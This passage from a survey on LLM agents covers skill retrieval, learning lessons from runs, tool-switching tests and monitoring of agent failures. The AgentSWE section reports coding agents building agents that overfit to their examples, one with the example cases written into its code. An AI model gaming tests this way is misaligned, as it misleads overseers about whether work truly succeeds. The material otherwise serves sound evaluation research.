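Better search helps in some libraries. *SkillFusion* (2026) cites an experiment with 80,000 skills in which searching their full text, rather than only names and descriptions, ranked a correct skill first 31 to 44 percentage points more often. In Liu and colleagues' study, searching full text raised the share of correct skills among the first five results by only two points. The gain may have been smaller because their agent could already inspect candidates and search again.

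Other researchers use the links between skills. *SkillTrace* (2026) starts with a few skills that match the request and follows recorded dependencies to find the others, reaching a 53.17% success rate on SkillsBench. *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small model that predicts which skills to load, how many and in what order. Within a fixed library, it was more reliable than a larger general-purpose model. Both methods depend on knowing the library's structure, so they may miss unrecorded links, as may the dependency-based menus described earlier.

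### A lesson that was true once

An agent that learns from a single run can easily draw too general a lesson. Suppose the consultancy's agent calls `find_invoice` without a client's name, gets an error, reads the calendar and succeeds. It might conclude that whenever a request names no client, it should take the next one in the calendar. That rule works for this request but would fail for "Send the client who phoned this morning their invoice".

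Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, let the agent use such a lesson immediately but make it wait before applying it to other tasks. Their method, StepLearn, works like this:

1. After an error, a change on the page or several steps without progress, a small model writes a lesson. It states when the lesson applies, what to do and what should happen as a result.
2. The agent can use the lesson from its next step until the end of the current task.
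3. In later tasks, the lesson stays hidden from the agent. Whenever the agent takes an action of the relevant kind, the software records the lesson's prediction beforehand and compares it with the outcome.
4. The agent gets the lesson back once at least two later tasks have confirmed it and at least 67% of the conclusive tests agree. If it does badly after that, the software withdraws it.

Two confirmations and one contradiction just miss the threshold, at 66.7%.

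Zhao and colleagues tested StepLearn on 155 website tasks and 134 simulated household tasks, giving the agent five attempts at each. With GPT-5-mini, StepLearn's average success rate was 59.9% on the website tasks, compared with 55.6% for the best rival method and 46.5% without learning. On the household tasks, the rates were 84.0% for StepLearn, 71.3% for the best rival method and 21.6% without learning.

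Although each task had five attempts, most of the gain must come from the current attempt or from other tasks, not from repeating the same task. First attempts alone succeeded 58.7% and 85.1% of the time, close to the averages over all five rounds. This is good evidence that learning carries over to variants of a task, but hardly any evidence that it carries over to new combinations, because Zhao and colleagues left out the six tasks that involved more than one website, and lessons from one site don't carry over to another.

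In the same experiment, average success on the household tasks fell from 84.0% to 76.4% when the researchers stopped withdrawing lessons that had proved unhelpful. Without those withdrawals, success dropped from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth. This comparison removed the later monitoring but kept the waiting period, so it supports dropping bad lessons more directly than delaying trust in new ones.

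Waiting to trust a lesson might not protect the consultancy. If the lesson predicts only that the calendar will return a client, every calendar reading confirms it, even when the client is the wrong one. The lesson could also pass a stricter test that requires the right client, if the next few requests without a name all happen to concern upcoming meetings. Delaying trust filters out lessons that worked by chance, but it tests a lesson only on the kinds of request that arrive.

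### A preferred tool that stops working

A lesson that was correct when an agent learned it can become outdated. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agent handles scheduling requests using three groups of tools that do the same job. Only one group works reliably at any time, and the agent has to work out which one from its successes and failures. Over 90 turns, the reliable group can change after turns 15, 40 and 65, while the tools' names and descriptions stay the same.

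The table compares what happened after turn 40 when the reliable group stayed the same and when it switched to one that had never worked before. The last column gives the share of periods in which the agent used exactly the same groups on every turn.

| | Tasks completed, no change (%) | Tasks completed, new group (%) | Fixed routine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 87 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 | 66 | 50 |
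| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 60 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 39 | 66 |

The three models that often settled into a fixed routine lost 28 to 41 points. These routines resemble the memorised order that training produced in OpenAgent, but they developed within a single session.

GPT-5.5 did better mainly because it tried several groups on most turns after the switch and usually included the one that worked. Only a quarter of its calls went to that group. This approach is reasonable for looking up a free slot, but with a tool like `send_email`, it could send Harlow the same message three times.

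Ye found that a short instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded, and to switch groups after a failure, greatly helped the stronger models. Ye scores agents by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so a perfect score is 1. GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models barely improved. The job never changes in this test, so it covers repeated tasks under new conditions. The instruction also depends on failures being visible. If the old tool kept returning plausible but outdated meeting times, an agent following the instruction would keep using it.

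### An agent tuned to its examples

Developers increasingly ask a coding agent to write or improve another agent, guided by a few example tasks. The resulting agent may handle those examples and little else. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 25 such jobs. Ten jobs required building a complete agent from a written description and two examples. The researchers then tested each new agent on six unseen cases, some of which combined requirements that the description stated but the examples left out.

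Eleven of the 50 agents created this way scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of them had the two example cases written into its code.

Overfitting only partly explains such low scores. Across the created agents whose runs the researchers traced, 58% of runs on unseen cases failed a basic validity check, usually because the program crashed or ran out of time. Five other jobs allow a cleaner comparison, because the coding agent started from a working agent and the visible and unseen tasks came from the same pool. On average, its changes raised scores by 13.1 points on the visible tasks and 1.8 on the unseen ones.

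In one of these jobs, two coding agents each wrote a set of fixed procedures and had the agent choose between them by keywords in the request. Scores on visible tasks rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points, but scores on unseen tasks fell by about 15 points in both cases. The consultancy would have the same problem if its agent started the usual invoice procedure whenever a request contained the word "invoice", because the calendar request contains it too.

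The unseen cases mix variants with new combinations, so *AgentSWE* can't show how much each contributed to the loss. On two of the creation jobs, Wang and colleagues also varied the number of examples and had the coding agent build each version three times. Going from no examples to two raised the average score from 0 to 34.3 on translating scientific papers and from 4.2 to 33.5 on making slides. With four examples, the averages fell to 33.2 and 15.2. Scores varied a lot between builds, but adding examples clearly didn't guarantee better results.

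Before the agent keeps a new skill or procedure, the consultancy could use its next few examples to test it on requests with other dependency graphs, such as one where the agent must check a calendar between finding an invoice and sending it. If the skill makes those requests fail, the agent should keep it only for the errand it came from.

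## What can continuous monitoring detect and repair?

Even if the consultancy tests each new skill on other dependency graphs, its agent will encounter untested combinations of tools. Continuous monitoring can catch some of the resulting failures. Monitors are good at detecting explicit errors and tool results that break a known rule. They are much worse at predicting which runs will fail, and acting on a correct prediction can still do more harm than good.

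### From a recorded run to a response

A monitor works in four steps:

1. The harness records the trajectory.
2. Software computes signals from the record, such as the number of failed calls or another model's estimate that the run will fail.
3. The software compares each signal with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms.
4. If a signal crosses its threshold, the harness responds, for example by retrying, asking the user or handing the job to a person.

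The record should include what each tool received as well as what the model wrote, because software between the two can change a call. If that software replaced Harlow's address with a default one, the trajectory would look correct, but the email would go to the wrong person. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) reports that judges given only the call and its result wrongly blame the model for such changes. Their agreement with the correct diagnosis was at most κ = 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the paper's own method reached 0.77.

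A monitor can prevent a mistaken email only if it checks the email before `send_email` runs. If it reads the trajectory afterwards, it can only prompt the agent to send an apology.

### Which signals reveal a silent failure?

Take the silent failure in which the agent moves Harlow's meeting but emails the old time. The usual signals differ in whether they would catch it:

| Signal | Would it catch the old meeting time? |
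|---|---|
| Tool errors and empty results | No, because every call returns a normal result |
| A dependency graph absent from the logs | It flags the run, but would also flag a correct one |
| The model's uncertainty | Only if the model doubts the time |
| Disagreement between repeated runs | Only if another run reads the calendar again |
| A second model's judgement | Only if the judge notices that the time is out of date |
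| A check of the final state | Yes, if it compares the email with the calendar |

Tool errors are the easiest signal to collect. Most models in *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) succeeded less often when they made more tool-call errors. In *CostBench* (2025), the most common failed call was to a tool whose inputs weren't available yet, an error to expect from an agent that has the dependencies between tools wrong. A sudden rise in such errors may therefore indicate unfamiliar combinations.

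The agent itself usually notices an explicit error but often overlooks a wrong value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and compared undisturbed trials with trials in which one tool call returned either an error or a plausible wrong value, such as a number altered by 20% to 60%. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of undisturbed trials, so wrong values raised the rate by only 32 percentage points. Telling the agents to check each result made no measurable difference.

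A monitor can check results without relying on the agent's attention. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, derive rules from records of normal runs. For example, a price is always positive, a status always comes from a short list, or one date never precedes another. In one test, these rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results. That false-alarm rate applies to each result, so if errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a correct run with 20 results is

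1 − (1 − 0.0139)^20 ≈ 24%

For five results it is 7%.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested their rules on workflows left out of the records used to derive them. The rules still worked, which is encouraging for new combinations of tools. The consultancy could derive rules for a normal invoice from routine errands and apply them to errands that involve the calendar. But the rules cover only known kinds of fault, and detection fell to 46% on faults that were modelled on real incidents and lay outside the rules. The rules also wouldn't catch Harlow's old meeting time, because the time was correct when the agent read it from the calendar.

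Software can detect a new dependency graph by matching values across calls. If "Harlow" appears in a calendar result and then in the arguments of `find_invoice`, the software draws an arrow from the calendar call to `find_invoice`. This distinguishes two runs that call the same tools in the same order but with different dependencies. However, this method would miss the arrow from `find_invoice` to `move_event`, because the invoice amount never appears in the `move_event` call.

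A more specific version would flag a value that the agent read before changing the same record. That would catch the old meeting time, but common benchmarks provide little evidence of how well it works. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to plant outdated values in 660 recorded runs of tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. They found only 16 suitable places, all in six runs, so a monitor could do well on tau-bench without catching any outdated values.

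The model's uncertainty is a weak signal if the agent has no reason to doubt itself. An agent that still has "Thursday at ten" in its history may be confident about it. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) looked for early signs of failure in the internal activations of two open models. Its method was barely better than chance at telling failed runs from successful runs of the same task. The paper did not test the models' own reports of confidence.

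Repeated runs can disagree for harmless reasons, or because both are wrong in different ways. In Kraishan's experiment, two undisturbed runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a monitor that looked for disagreement would flag more than a third of tasks even when every tool worked. Runs can also agree and still be wrong, because a habit can lead the agent to the same mistake every time. The consultancy would also need to run the repeats on a copy of its calendar and mailbox, or each one would send another email.

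A second model can judge the run, but its accuracy depends on what it is asked. Kraishan's judge agreed with a person in 85.9% of cases on whether an agent had treated a result as a problem (κ = 0.69). When the judge also had to distinguish acknowledging a problem from explaining it away, κ was 0.47. Judging whether a whole task succeeded can be even harder, as the wrongly accepted runs in the SOLO experiments show. *ToolFailBench* takes a majority vote between two model judges and a rule-based classifier. This reduces the effect of a single judge's mistake but doesn't help when the judges tend to miss the same problems.

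Checks of the final state are the most dependable way to catch silent failures, because they test what the agent changed. The consultancy could require every meeting time in an outgoing email to match the calendar. Once written, that rule applies to any combination of tools. Such checks can also find work the agent left undone. Most of the failures studied in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) were omissions, where the agent stopped before the task was complete.

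Rules can't settle every question, such as which client an ambiguous request refers to. Panthi and Abdelfattah cite a production system in which people reading the output were the first to catch 70% of the silent failures.

### What would an alarm on new combinations achieve?

Suppose an agent runs 1,000 times. One hundred runs use new tool combinations, and half of those fail. The other 900 use familiar combinations, and 5% of those fail. An alarm flags 80% of the runs with new combinations and 10% of those with familiar ones, whether or not they succeed.

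| | Runs | Failures | Flagged runs | Flagged failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations | 100 | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| Familiar combinations | 900 | 45 | 90 | 4.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 95 | 170 | 44.5 |

The alarm catches 47% of the failures. If reviewers fix every failure it flags, the success rate rises from 90.5% to about 95%. This helps users but doesn't improve the agent, which would still fail on half of the new combinations without the reviewers.

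About three-quarters of the flagged runs are correct, so the reviewers spend most of their time on work that needs no repair. Still, checking 170 runs at random would find only about 16 failures. The alarm is weakest on familiar runs, where its flags take up more than half of the reviewers' time and find four or five failures. If the company could identify new combinations perfectly and review only those, it would find 50 failures in 100 reviews.

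The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure and can still repair it, which isn't true of an email that has already gone.

### Can a monitor tell which run will fail?

The alarm in this example can identify which kind of request is riskier, but not which individual runs of that kind will fail. AUROC, a common measure of prediction, can hide this limitation. It is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The invented alarm scores 0.66 across all 1,000 runs but 0.5 within each group.

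Real monitors have much the same weakness. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of an agent that tried to fix two software bugs ten times each, and succeeded nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor based only on these success rates would score 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.5 on either bug alone.

They then compared repeated runs of the same task by the same model. Across more than 67,000 coding runs by one strong model, predictors that read the first two to twenty turns scored 0.66 to 0.67 overall but only about 0.5 within tasks. In another collection of runs, from weaker models, the within-task score rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. Failures were also harder to predict in more capable models. Among 17 models, the within-task score was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest.

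Shi and Assunção (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, using 3,492 coding runs by seven models. Their predictors that read the trajectory scored about 0.62, while a score based only on how many other models had failed to fix the same bug reached 0.92. After they controlled for the bug's difficulty and which model had run, reading the trajectory did not measurably improve prediction.

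The two studies share an author and mostly concern coding, so they aren't fully independent evidence about office tools. But *CatchBench*, by a different group, found weak signals in customer service too. No early-warning method reached 0.70 on tau-bench, even when given the complete run. The best method averaged 0.82 on coding tasks, but failed runs there tended to be shorter, and run length alone explained much of the result.

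Zhao and colleagues also measured progress as a fraction of the finished run, which is impossible during live monitoring because the run's final length is still unknown. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested a published monitor, it scored 0.63 a quarter of the way through the run, but 0.57 at a fixed number of turns, a checkpoint that a live monitor could use.

Knowing which tasks are hard still helps decide where to direct effort. In a replay of recorded runs with a budget of two million tokens, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues solved 162 tasks by favouring those with the best chance of success for the tokens they would use, compared with 53 when they took tasks in turn. The consultancy could likewise send requests with new dependency graphs to a stronger model or to human review. It shouldn't stop a run just because the combination is new, since half of such runs in the example succeed.

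### Noticing that something has changed

All of these rates can drift as the requests, the tools or the model change. Suppose new combinations rise from 10% to 20% of the requests in the example. The overall success rate falls from 90.5% to 86%, even though the agent handles each kind of request as well as before. To distinguish this change from a decline in the agent's performance, the company needs to track the share of requests with new dependency graphs separately from the failure rate on familiar errands.

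Noticing a change also takes time. Suppose the company checks the final state of 100 familiar runs a week and normally finds five failures. If it sets an alarm for 12 or more, the alarm will go off by chance about once in 230 weeks. If the true failure rate doubles to 10%, the alarm has a 30% chance of going off each week, so the average wait is more than three weeks. Setting the alarm for nine or more would shorten the wait to about a week and a half, but it would cause a false alarm roughly every 16 weeks.

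New combinations of tools are rarer than familiar ones, so it takes longer to detect a change in how well the agent handles them. If five of ten such runs normally fail each week, a week with eight failures could easily be chance. Rules that check each tool's output can detect problems sooner, because a single invalid value, such as a negative price, is enough to show that something is wrong with the tool.

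### Finding the step that went wrong

To repair the agent, someone has to work out where the failure began. Researchers call this failure attribution, and usually look for the decisive step that introduced the error. In *CatchBench*, Zhao and colleagues gave eleven model judges 126 failed runs in which people had marked that step. GPT-5.5 did best, identifying it in 45.2% of runs, compared with 11.9% for random guesses. In separate tests, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. The judges saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, so they may not have seen all the evidence.

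The Harlow failure would be especially hard to locate because the decisive step, a second calendar reading, is missing from the trajectory. A judge might choose the email instead, which contains the wrong time but isn't where the trouble began. Since omissions are common, a monitor that always flags the last step could look more useful than it is.

Even human annotators need conventions for deciding which steps contributed to an agent's failure. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), for example, if an agent repeats a failed search without changing it, annotators mark every attempt after the first as contributing to the failure.

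A larger collection, Who&When Pro, avoids some of this ambiguity because the cause of each of its 12,326 failures is known. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers inserted an error into each of thousands of successful runs and kept only the runs that failed as a result. But an inserted error may be easier to recognise than an unfamiliar combination of tools in which each call looks normal.

The consultancy can test a diagnosis in a similar way. It could restore a copy of the calendar and mailbox to their state just after the move, insert the missing calendar reading and let the agent continue. If the email now has the right time, the diagnosis is probably correct. Because runs vary by chance, the consultancy should repeat the test several times, both with and without the inserted reading.

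### Which response helps?

The best response depends on why the run failed and on how much damage another attempt could do.

| Response | When it fits | Delay before it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The agent usually succeeds, and a repeated action does no harm | Seconds or minutes |
| Ask the user | The request leaves out a necessary detail | Until the user replies |
| Decline | No available tool can do the job | None, but the job remains undone |
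| Hand over to a person | The agent keeps failing, or a mistake would be costly | Until someone is free |
| Create a test and training case | Similar requests are likely to come up again | Days or weeks, usually too late for the current user |

Retrying helps most when the failure was due to chance. Shi and Assunção examined repeated runs by two older Llama models and attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs of the same model on the same bug, so a second attempt has a real chance of working. But in their data on seven newer models, 45% of failures were on bugs that none of the models fixed, so switching models wouldn't have helped in those cases.

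If the agent fails because of a habit, a plain retry may repeat it. Passing every failed coding run to a second model raised success by 6.9 points, but this assumed perfect failure detection. Choosing the most promising model for each bug in advance added only 0.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 6.9-point gain therefore came mainly from having another attempt.

Interrupting an agent in the middle of a run can make it worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict failure. When it raised an alarm, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The change in the success rate is

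p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the share of tasks the agent would fail without interruption, r is the share of those failures that the interruption turns into successes, and d is the share of successes it turns into failures. The interruption helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d).

The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, but this came from runs on only 21 test tasks, so it may largely reflect how difficult those tasks were. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, the best kind of interruption left GLM-4.7's success rate unchanged but cut MiniMax-M2.1's from 64.0% to 38.5%. Almost all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that were about to succeed.

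In ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agents usually failed, interruptions did some good. The best kind raised Qwen-3-8B's success from 5.8% to 8.6%. In a pilot of 50 tasks there, interruptions rescued about 12% of failures and spoiled about 56% of successes, so they could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. Half of the new combinations in the invented example fail. With the same rates of rescue and harm, interrupting them would lower success by 22 points:

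0.5 × 12% − 0.5 × 56% = −22%

These rates come from one model and one environment, so the consultancy would have to measure its own. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks.

They also compared the best possible results of interrupting a run and of choosing between two finished runs. On HotPotQA, interrupting runs based on perfect predictions would add 4.0 to 7.7 points, while perfect selection would add 6.7 to 11.0. But selection needs a good verifier, and Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study in which agents couldn't reliably identify which of several runs had solved the task.

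*Outcome Monitors* gives the clearest evidence that monitoring can improve results. When a tool result broke one of the monitor's rules, the monitor added a note naming the problem and listing other tools the agent could use. The agent then decided what to do. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested four models on 80 difficult workflows with silent faults, and completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1% with the monitor.

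The list of alternative tools mattered more than the warning. Without the list, the improvement disappeared, and a more detailed diagnosis made no measurable difference. An agent facing a new combination of tools may therefore benefit more from being told "read the calendar again with `list_events`" than "the meeting time looks wrong". However, the test workflows deliberately included alternative routes, which many real jobs may lack.

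The improvement was smaller in other settings. On 50 retail tasks from tau-bench, completion rose by 14 points for one model and 12 for another. Notes about impossible order statuses helped a lot, but notes about payments that didn't add up had no measured effect. On a separate set of AppWorld tasks, the notes had no measured net effect. All these studies used benchmarks, and Panthi and Abdelfattah planted the faults, so the results don't show how often monitoring would help an ordinary office.

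### From a caught failure to a tested update

None of these immediate responses changes how the agent handles the next request. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* finds that systems with several agents rarely turn a diagnosis into lasting improvement. The consultancy could do so for the Harlow failure as follows:

1. Save the request and a copy of the calendar, invoices and mailbox as they were before the run, with private details replaced.
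2. Write a check for the right file, the right recipient and the meeting time now in the calendar.
3. Create variants with other clients and amounts. Include invoices below €10,000, so that an agent that has merely learned to move every meeting fails.
4. Use some variants to improve the agent's notes, instructions or weights, and keep the rest for testing.
5. Run the old and new versions on the unused variants and on familiar errands. Release the new version only if it does better on the variants without doing worse on the errands.
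6. Keep the old version, so that the consultancy can restore it if monitoring finds a problem after release.

The tests on familiar errands are regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. They should come before the update, because a small loss on common requests can outweigh a large gain on rare ones. In the invented example, suppose an update raises success on new combinations from 50% to 70% but lowers success on familiar ones from 95% to 92%. The overall rate is then

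0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 92% = 89.8%

which is lower than the original 90.5%.

A short test suite could easily miss that three-point loss. If the old and new versions are tested on separate sets of familiar tasks, the consultancy needs about 540 tasks per version before the loss is twice its standard error. Running both versions on the same tasks often reduces that number. Checks on the final state make this practical, because nobody has to read hundreds of runs.

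The choice of failures also affects what the agent learns. In the invented example, the alarm catches 80% of the failures on new combinations but only 10% of those on familiar ones. A test suite built only from flagged runs would therefore contain nine failures on new combinations for every one on a familiar combination, although the two kinds of failure are almost equally common. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged runs would help correct this. About 6% of them are failures, so a sample of 100 should include about six that the alarm missed.
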